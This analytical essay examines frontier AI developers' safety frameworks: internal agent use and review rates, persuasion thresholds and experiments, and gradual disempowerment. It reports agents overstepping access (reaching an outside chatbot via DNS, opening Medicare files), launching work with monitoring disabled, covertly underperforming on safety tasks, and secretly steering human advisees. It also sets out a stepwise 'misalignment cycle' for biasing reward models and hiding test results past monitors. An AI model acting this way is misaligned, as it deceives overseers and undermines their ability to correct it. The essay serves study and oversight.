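An AI developer can use a model for months before most customers do. Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, according to a reply to critics by Dario Amodei, which thezvi reprints. Amodei gives the delay as an example of caution, since the company let only a limited set of partners use the models while it strengthened its safeguards against hacking. Such a delay makes it harder for criminals to use a model, but it does not limit what the model does for its developer in the meantime.

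### Why many duties begin at release

Companies wrote their early rules mainly to prevent misuse, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledged of Anthropic's policy, and most people cannot use a model until it is released. Release is also a convenient point to apply a rule because it has a date, somebody has to approve it, and the public can see whether the company has published its test results. Internal use often has no such point. A few researchers try an unfinished model, their colleagues start using it too, and before long it may be writing much of the company's code.

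Safeguards designed for customers may not cover everyone else who can use a model, even though misuse should be easier to control before release, when the company chooses who gets access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without adequate screening. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the logging as well as the blocking, so anyone looking for misuse later would have to go back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had built the safeguards its threshold called for, but they covered only some of the ways to reach the model.

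Whether a model is released matters much less if the danger comes from a misaligned model that already has access to the company's systems. Anthropic treats this as a priority threat. It expects that models about as capable as its own research scientists would routinely carry out major technical work with very little human oversight. The risk of harm would depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them.

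### Work, then review, then decisions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Taken far enough, this would lead to a system that designs its own successor, though the company says it has not reached that point. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for Apollo Research, divide the handover into three parts:

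- **Work:** agents write research code, produce and filter training data, and supply the scores that guide a new model's training.
- **Review:** agents check other agents' work and watch for harmful behaviour.
- **Decisions:** agents choose which research questions to pursue, and approve steps that are hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run, a release or a reduction in oversight.

The handover is complete when agents develop their successors without human direction, work, review or approval. Apollo reports that companies expect this in 2027 or 2028, but its sources are a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and an OpenAI post about its research, and neither company is bound by them.

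Competition pushes companies in this direction because the remaining human steps limit how fast the whole process can go. If a project has ten human steps of equal length, and AI could do any of them almost instantly, automating the first shortens the project by a tenth. When only two human steps are left, automating one halves the remaining time, so the last few human checks slow the project the most relative to its length. According to an Anthropic study that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Claude's sessions at the company consist of "around 80% idly waiting for human input". Without that waiting, the sessions could run about five times as fast.

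### What the figures on AI-led research mean

Apollo's report states that Claude writes over 90% of the code accepted into Anthropic's codebase. This figure comes from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of two new models, but Apollo's summary attributes it to another Anthropic page, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That page also has a figure of over 90%, but it is the share of research work in which Claude at least collaborates with people. In June, The Next Web had reported a lower share of code in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

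Neither figure shows who is in charge, because a researcher can decide exactly what a program should do, have Claude write every line, and check the result before using it.

Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring control. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated its research work on a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from no use of AI to full automation. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach the highest level in any area Anthropic measured.

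The measurement behind this increase is new, and Anthropic carried it out itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries its own risk. The word "leads" can also mislead, because a person still supervises and approves work at that level. The index therefore does not show that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions, which is what Pistillo and colleagues take the increase to mean in their summary. Later in their report, they accept that people still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions.

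METR's study of Anthropic also found a large human role. In findings quoted by thezvi, staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a response reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI working on its own could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

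Agents nevertheless do a very large amount of work. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. In November, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. This is not necessarily equivalent to 5.7 extra researchers per person, because an agent's workday may produce much more or much less than a person's.

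### How much of it people review

Apollo puts the share of agent activity that people review at less than 0.01%. Anthropic's own numbers give a much smaller share, though the company does not publish the total from which to calculate it directly. Its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which comes to about 100,000 a week. That implies a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. About 50 reach a person:

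- 50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005%
- 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%

People therefore review roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. Apollo's higher limit of 0.01% also accounts for OpenAI, whose March figures imply that it sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' transcripts to people for review.

These percentages exclude a good deal of checking. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, where an automated monitor also examines every action before it happens. In August that monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Employees also look at the work agents do for them. In June, The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that people were still reviewing code there. But Anthropic has warned that its teams "may accept code changes they don't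 fully understand".

Reviewing a tiny share can be enough if it contains the right cases. Banks' fraud teams see very few of their customers' payments because software picks out the suspicious ones. Similarly, the 50 transcripts that people see at Anthropic are enough only if they would include a serious act of sabotage.

Pistillo and colleagues propose finding out by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get through the whole review process. In an invented example, a company plants 100 flaws. Its monitors flag 90, an automated second review passes 45 of those to people, and people recognise 40. The first and last stages work well, but 60 flaws still get through. US airport security uses a similar test, projecting fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that screeners watch.

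Apollo has run tests of this kind on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which AI summarises flagged transcripts and people read them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The lack of evidence about how well the review works is therefore more worrying than the low review rate.

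Review also has to be quick. In September, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later, according to Webull. A serious incident could produce far more alerts than usual. At 50 transcripts a week, staff would need 100 weeks to review 5,000, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

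### How an agent could influence its successor

For Apollo, the most serious danger is that a misaligned agent helps to build the next model and passes its misalignment on. This could happen in five steps:

1. A company asks the agent to do a routine job, such as filtering training data or building a reward model, which is a separate model that scores the new model's answers during training.
2. The agent makes a small change that favours its own aims. It might give slightly higher scores to answers that leave out a mistake, but only when the subject is safety monitoring.
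3. Training makes the new model more likely to produce answers that score well, so it learns to hide mistakes from its monitors.
4. Agents also help to run the new model's safety tests and summarise the results. The misaligned agent leaves out the tests most likely to expose the habit, or describes a bad result as a minor problem.
5. The company concludes that the new model is safe and gives it the old agent's job, perhaps with wider access. The new model is more capable, and it helps to build the next one.

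Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". An agent could also do damage without touching the new model, by doing safety research badly so that people do not find a problem in time. A shorter version of the argument, by astrangeattractor in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also distinguishes sabotaging alignment experiments from poisoning the training of future systems.

Agents already produce training data, supply reward scores and analyse test results. Models can also learn the wrong behaviour from accidental training errors. Webull reports that a bug in the training data for Mythos 5 caused the model to learn some undesirable behaviours that Anthropic had wanted it to flag. Anthropic caught the problem during training, which is some evidence that its checks work, at least against accidents.

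There is also evidence for the step in which tests fail. Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model called "Hacker-Opus", and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests could not distinguish it from the company's production models. OpenAI's agents have launched work with monitoring disabled. OpenAI has also published an incident report titled *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*.

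The complete cycle is still conjecture, and Apollo labels its diagram of it "illustrative". The agent would need to keep the same aim across many separate jobs, predict how a small change in the data would affect a much larger model, and get that change past both the monitors and the tests. The evidence on scheming does not show that current models can do all of this. But an agent that works on thousands of jobs has many opportunities to try, and a failed attempt could look like an ordinary mistake.

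In a milder version, an agent that tends to cut corners might, without any plan, approve training examples that reward cutting corners because they look fine to it. The next model could cut corners a little more and approve even worse examples. This seems more likely than deliberate sabotage, and better tests would have a good chance of catching it because the agent would not be trying to hide anything.

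Keeping people in charge of the final decision would help only if they formed their own opinion. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial at Anthropic in which AI agents advised people while secretly favouring one of the options. People chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86% of the choices, but a person's approval of a decision is still weak evidence that the person made it.

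### Two incidents involving OpenAI's internal systems

On 20 July 2026, the day it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one meant to work on long tasks with little supervision. A rule that took effect only at release would not have required this pause. OpenAI's framework treats long-range autonomy as a research category, so it has no threshold for how long a model may work unsupervised. An AI judging only by thresholds would therefore have had no reason to recommend the pause.

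In the second incident, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. BBC News described this as a world first. The agent affected people who had no dealings with OpenAI and could not have known that it was operating. If a company's agents can reach a government's files, the case for treating its internal use of AI as a private matter is weak.

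Pistillo and colleagues count the Medicare case among a series of incidents this year that began in internal deployment. They use the term broadly to include agents in tests and training runs, and OpenAI's rules for large-scale internal use may not cover those agents.

### What frameworks and laws require

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both take some account of internal use, but neither company has a fixed limit on how much authority it may give agents. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents took on more research, but it had not said which decisions.

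The law covers internal use of AI to some extent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send regular summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information about the handover. A company could describe its general approach to internal risk without disclosing whether agents or people approve its training runs.

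Outsiders therefore know mainly what companies choose to tell them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the available evidence on automated AI research "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Even METR's unusually close study of Anthropic lacked a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety, which was dropped partway through, according to Apollo. Anthropic itself estimates that safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research during one week in July.

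More disclosure may be coming. California's Government Operations Agency recommended on 16 November that the state require companies to report how automated their research is. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators a level of access to internal systems and data comparable to its own employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The proposed FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act in Congress would give the government emergency powers over dangerous AI, but officials could use them only if they knew about a problem inside a company.

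Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised it as weaker than the company's main policy and for having "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's summary of his reply.

Flexibility is useful when models and methods change every few months, since a fixed rule could forbid a sensible use of agents or require a test that no longer works. But a binding promise would matter most in the compliance framework, because SB 53 obliges a company to comply with the framework it publishes. This gives companies a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework and put them in a voluntary policy that they can change.

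### The four answers for internal use

1. Does the framework name the hazard? In part. OpenAI and Anthropic both address internal use, but neither framework treats the transfer of review and decisions to agents as a hazard in its own right.

2. Does it have a threshold? There is none for how much authority agents hold. Anthropic's AI-research threshold looks like one, but it mainly measures whether AI has doubled the speed of progress. That could happen while people still made every important decision. A company could also let agents approve its training runs without speeding up at all. The alternative way to meet the threshold, with models able to replace all research staff, concerns what models can do and says nothing about what the company allows them to decide.

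3. Can tests show in time that the threshold is met? There is no threshold to test for, though one would be fairly easy to check, since a company can list the decisions its agents may make. It is much harder to know whether human reviewers would catch sabotage, and neither company has published a test of this.

4. Does meeting it require a stop? No. OpenAI may require safeguards for internal use, and Anthropic may have to explain why the risk is low, but neither company must stop when agents take over a particular decision.

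As of November, people still approved the most important steps at both companies, so the handover alone was a weak reason to judge that they should halt. The reason would be much stronger if a company let agents approve the training of their own successors before testing whether its reviewers could catch sabotage. An AI judging only by the frameworks' thresholds would not object in either case.

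## Persuasion: a risk one company dropped and another added

The AI advisers in Anthropic's trial influenced decisions by persuading the decision-makers. OpenAI removed its persuasion thresholds in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added one five months later.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

Persuasion was one of the original categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A model reached the Critical threshold, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's policy at the time was not to release any model that posed more than a medium risk, so persuasiveness alone could have kept a model from being released.

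OpenAI dropped the category in the 2025 version. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company would also stop testing models for persuasion before release. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and pointed to other protections. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies banned political campaigning and lobbying, and staff investigated misuse such as influence operations. The company also supported state laws and a technical standard for recording where content came from.

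Several critics told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, pointed out that models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that the danger depends on the audience and could be very serious for children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading a risk just as their models came closer to posing it.

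A researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, defended the change. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service because the risk is vaguer than that of a weapon and is hard to test for before release.

He was right about the difficulty, but in the same revision OpenAI introduced its research categories, partly to cover dangers that nobody could yet measure well. It included nuclear weapons in them but not persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many milder problems, but argues that no society could cope with a model at the old Critical level. A company would need to start measuring persuasion long before a model reached that level.

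### What Google DeepMind added

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" (its term for a threshold) for harmful manipulation. The level remains in the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, to the point where people could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

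Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It included manipulation because its early research suggested this was one of the areas most likely to lead to severe harm. It also agrees with part of OpenAI's argument, since it expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and thinks society can defend itself. But it keeps the threshold, and uses these points to justify moderate security for the model's weights.

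If a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind must make a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. The company can keep developing the model or use it internally without those release safeguards, provided it considers the weights secure enough. When weighing the risk of a release, it may also consider that other companies' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

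The company does have a way to test for manipulation. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios in 2025 that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. In a March study, Google DeepMind (2026) measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to an AI explicitly told to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or non-AI material. It then measured their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. The study covered both how well a model can manipulate people and how readily it does so.

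OpenAI partly brought the risk back in May 2026, when it listed harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. OpenAI estimates how likely and severe the harm would be for the other three risks in that document, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation.

### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The strongest recent evidence on how persuasive models have become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint mainly by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

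In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each participant a human or AI persuader without revealing which. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

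The AI moved people by about 13 percentage points more than the control conversation did. Every human group did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
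| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The median canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations over their career. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the other groups, and none was larger than the AI's average.

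Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Debaters who had lost to the AI then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

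Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed had a much bigger effect, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. It normally replied with about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted how far people moved very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up. A company that wanted a less persuasive product could therefore start with shorter, slower answers, though users might not like them.

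In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

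### What happened months later

Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate their proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

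A shift of 1.9 points from one short conversation is still notable, but it is weak evidence of lasting changes in belief. The follow-up also covered only one or a few conversations. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

The experiments are even weaker evidence of large-scale harm. Participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger fifteen minutes of attention, which a campaign would struggle to get from most voters. The study did not measure changes in votes, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision. The human persuaders had to type every message, and they might have done better in person or with people who already trusted them. AI persuasion may simply replace human persuasion that was no more honest.

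### Why a threshold is hard to set

A model could contribute to a catastrophe by designing a pathogen for one person. Persuasion usually needs many conversations, none of which looks severe, and its total effect depends on how many people it reaches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people vote in an election and one party is on course to lose by 100,000 votes. It needs to win over just more than 50,000 of its rival's voters, because each one who switches narrows the gap by two. The party has a chatbot that changes the votes of 2% of the rival's supporters it talks to:

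- If it talks to 100,000 of them, 2,000 switch and the party still loses by 96,000.
- If it talks to 3 million of them, 60,000 switch and the party wins by 20,000.
- If it talks to 3 million of them months too early, and only a seventh of the effect survives until polling day, about 8,600 switch and the party loses by roughly 83,000.

The model is equally persuasive in all three cases. A weaker chatbot that changed only 1.5% of votes could produce the same winning margin if it talked to 4 million people, and a rival's chatbot might cancel the effect. Before release, a developer could perhaps measure the 2%, but it would have to guess almost everything else.

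Google DeepMind's threshold has this problem, because a model meets it only if severe harm can reasonably be expected. Testers therefore have to estimate how people will use the model as well as how persuasive it is. A purely experimental threshold, such as beating professional canvassers in a controlled trial, would avoid this, but models already in public use would have met it, and the evidence so far does not suggest that development should have stopped when they did.

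Reach matters much less when the targets are few and powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could try to persuade the people responsible for auditing it. An AI that convinced one safety officer to approve a dangerous training run might do more damage than one that swayed a million voters. Their experiments didn't test this, and an auditor with time to check the AI's claims might be harder to persuade than a survey participant. But a developer could test it fairly directly by having its own reviewers deal with a model instructed to mislead them.

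### One model, two verdicts

Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind built identical models, and trials found that these models could change people's political behaviour on a large scale. A threshold-anchored AI using Google DeepMind's framework would have a level to compare with those results, and would have grounds to object if it concluded that the model had reached that level. The same AI would have no grounds to object under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's policy, however strong the results were, because neither covers persuasion.

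The verdict could also have changed over time at a single company. An AI judging only by OpenAI's framework could have objected to a highly persuasive model in March 2025 but not in May, although the evidence about AI persuasion had hardly changed. OpenAI's promised rewrite of the framework might change the verdict again.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly disagree about whether manipulation could be severe enough to belong in a safety framework, and whether it is worth setting a threshold before anyone knows how to measure the risk properly. Different rules could also be justified if one company's products reached far more people, but neither company cites this reason. An AI that takes its developer's framework as its whole standard adopts one side of the disagreement without examining the arguments.

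### Do other policies already cover it?

OpenAI could fairly reply that the company still guards against persuasion, but in other documents. An influence operation may be easier to detect by examining hundreds of suspicious accounts than by testing the model, and staff can close those accounts without withholding the model from everyone else. The Model Spec also still addresses persuasion in broad terms. CNA reports that the October 2026 version tells models to help users make their own decisions, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found its "red line principles" unchanged.

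These protections have gaps, though. A ban on campaigning applies to customers who campaign, but a chatbot can also shift the views of someone who just asks it about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI companies could influence public debate themselves by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and a usage policy would not restrain the company that wrote it. Labels may not help much either, since the research they cite has not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

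Enforcement could also be difficult. The models in the experiments argued for political proposals when instructed to. That was legitimate research, but a campaign could write similar instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to talk to voters. If someone steals a model's weights and runs the model elsewhere, its developer can't monitor those conversations.

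Even if OpenAI's policies worked perfectly, an AI that consulted only the thresholds would not know whether staff were finding more influence operations or whether models were getting better at evading detection.

For now, omitting persuasion from a safety framework probably doesn't leave a gap. The experiments show that AI can persuade better than skilled people, but the effect drops sharply over time and evidence of harm outside experiments is lacking, so the case for halting development is weak. That could change if repeated conversations turned out to have lasting effects, or if models could reliably mislead the people who oversee them.

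### The four answers for persuasion

| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework name the hazard? | No, not since April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have a threshold? | No | No | Yes, one exploratory level |
| Can tests show in time that the threshold is met? | There is no threshold to test for | There is no threshold to test for; OpenAI prefers monitoring after release | Only in part; trials can measure persuasiveness, but not how many people the model will reach |
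| Does meeting it require a stop? | No | No | No, if the weights are secure enough; release has to wait until the risk is acceptable |

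## Gradual disempowerment: harm with no single dangerous model

The harm a persuasive chatbot can do depends largely on how many people use it. Gradual disempowerment depends on use even more, since it could happen without any AI system that was unusually persuasive, deceptive or good at hacking. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies just by letting AI take over more and more of the work, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Their argument comes down to five steps:

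1. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, attention and consent.
2. AI can replace much of that participation.
3. Competition rewards the institutions that replace people.
4. When people lose influence in one area, such as the economy, they also lose it in others, such as politics and culture.
5. The loss may become impossible to reverse.

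Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI on society, challenges most of these steps in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He calls the post rough notes, but several of the paper's authors replied, and the exchange is the fullest debate on the subject so far.

### What people keep when wages disappear

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people exercise deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because institutions cannot run without them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated even when no election is near. A general who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey. People rarely notice this second kind of influence because it has existed in every society.

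People would still have votes and property after automation, though. Davidson points out that they would still own companies and shares after wages had gone, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn something, competition from easily made copies might keep their pay close to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest.

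Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people who live on investments or benefits depend on the state more than workers do. Another reply compared a worker who loses savings but can keep earning with a pensioner who loses a pension and may starve. Kulveit also doubts that owning something on paper means controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say in how it collects money or how that money is used. One commenter objected that the British kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

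Davidson's objection applies much better to people who own a lot than to everyone else. He expects a small fraction of people to own the capital and accepts that economic power would become very concentrated. Someone without savings could still vote but could no longer strike.

### Whether a personal AI would be enough

AI might defend people's interests better than they can themselves. Davidson suggests everyone could have an AI that represents them politically and tells them truthfully what is happening. He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a great improvement, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

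Kulveit's own paper recommends developing personal AI representatives. In a separate post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, he thinks they would help somewhat, but companies and governments would have AI assistants too. Today, someone who sues a large company can sometimes outwit it, because its lawyers are only human. If both sides rely on AI, the company can pay for a much more capable system. It can also design its assistants to share information and follow one plan, whereas millions of personal assistants would work for people who want different things.

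Kulveit offers this as a bet, and says that researchers need a theory of how AI systems of unequal ability would bargain. One commenter proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful assistant and let the assistants debate in a kind of giant parliament. That could solve the problem of unequal assistants, but only if the government wanted its citizens to have power. Kulveit similarly concludes that people would need a state committed to empowering them.

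Making AI follow instructions also leaves open whose instructions it should follow. If a government's AI serves the institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. Kulveit warns that if it serves the president personally, the country is moving towards dictatorship.

### Whether anyone would refuse

A company that pays people to do what AI can do more cheaply will tend to lose business to one that uses AI. Governments face similar pressure from other governments, so Kulveit and colleagues regard restraint by a single country as a stopgap.

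Davidson finds it hard to see how this pressure could disempower the people at the top. He estimates that only dozens of people run the few countries and companies that lead in AI. With truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming and could agree to stop. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before AI takes over. Leaders who wanted to cooperate could also fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

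Ordinary people may be a bigger obstacle to gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios in general for treating society as passive. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to more recent strikes by screenwriters over AI. He also notes that feedback in these scenarios only makes the danger worse, although in practice job losses might produce a political movement that slows AI down. Reactions would probably differ between countries, too. The European Union, with stronger protections for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States.

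This is a good reason to doubt that the whole world would smoothly reach the same condition, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He thinks today's highly skilled workers may be better placed to organise, which is plausible while employers still need them.

### How a loss in one area could spread

The fourth step is the easiest to observe today. Companies that make money from AI can spend some of it on politics, and the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* notes that economic interest in AI is already turning into political influence. Human lobbyists are doing this for ordinary commercial reasons, so it doesn't require AI systems that lobby for themselves.

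*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes that gradual disempowerment would start in culture, because culture shapes the values people bring to voting and regulation. As evidence, it states that social media algorithms have already shifted election results, but it cites only a 2014 work for this, and researchers still disagree about how large such effects are.

Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state, if they reinforce one another, wouldn't keep one another healthy, given that they start out fairly healthy. He suggested that people with money would keep paying for culture they liked, which would limit how far AI could push it. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people like. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but whose posts still influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson thought the comparison failed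 because people will own the AI systems that produce culture.

Neither can settle this by argument alone, since the answer depends on which effects turn out to be stronger. But the links between the three areas make the obvious remedies less secure. If wages vanish and the state supports everyone, a failure of democracy would also threaten people's incomes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another.

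### Whether people could take control back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and never again having a realistic way to restore it. People could meet this definition while being numerous and prosperous.

Davidson's most practical objection is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. Governments could watch it develop, understand it far better than anyone does now, and use AI to help fix it. He concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, unlike work on sudden takeovers, where the first clear sign might come too late.

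The first of two main replies is that governments attend to emergencies. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which governments keep rescuing visibly collapsing industries while people's economic role shrinks unnoticed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up authority.

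The second reply is that people could gradually lose the means of recovery. An economic model from MIT shows how this might happen with knowledge. In the model, people who learn for themselves also add to a common stock of knowledge, and very accurate AI gives them less reason to learn. If the stock falls below a critical level, it may keep shrinking. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off, while very accurate AI makes them worse off. This is only a model, but it shows that useful advice could do lasting damage without misleading anyone.

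Opinions of the argument vary widely. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by thezvi, treats gradual disempowerment as the default even if developers solve alignment. Davidson guesses that, with alignment solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The argument is most convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence to a few. It gives much less reason to think that those few would then lose theirs, unless their AI systems were also somewhat misaligned.

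### A state that lives on taxes from AI

Tax shows how this could work in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country produces $1,000 billion a year. Workers receive 60% of this as wages and owners of capital receive the rest. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%.

Over the next 25 years, companies hand most work to AI. Output doubles, but wages fall to 10% of it:

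| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $1,000 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
| Capital income | $400 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Tax from wages | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax from capital | $80 billion | $360 billion |
| Total tax | $260 billion | $420 billion |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government has 62% more money than before and needs its workers much less. At the start, a strike by half the workforce would cost it about 35% of its revenue, not counting the effect of idle factories. By the end, the same strike would cost it about 7%. A threat by a few large AI companies to move abroad would matter far more.

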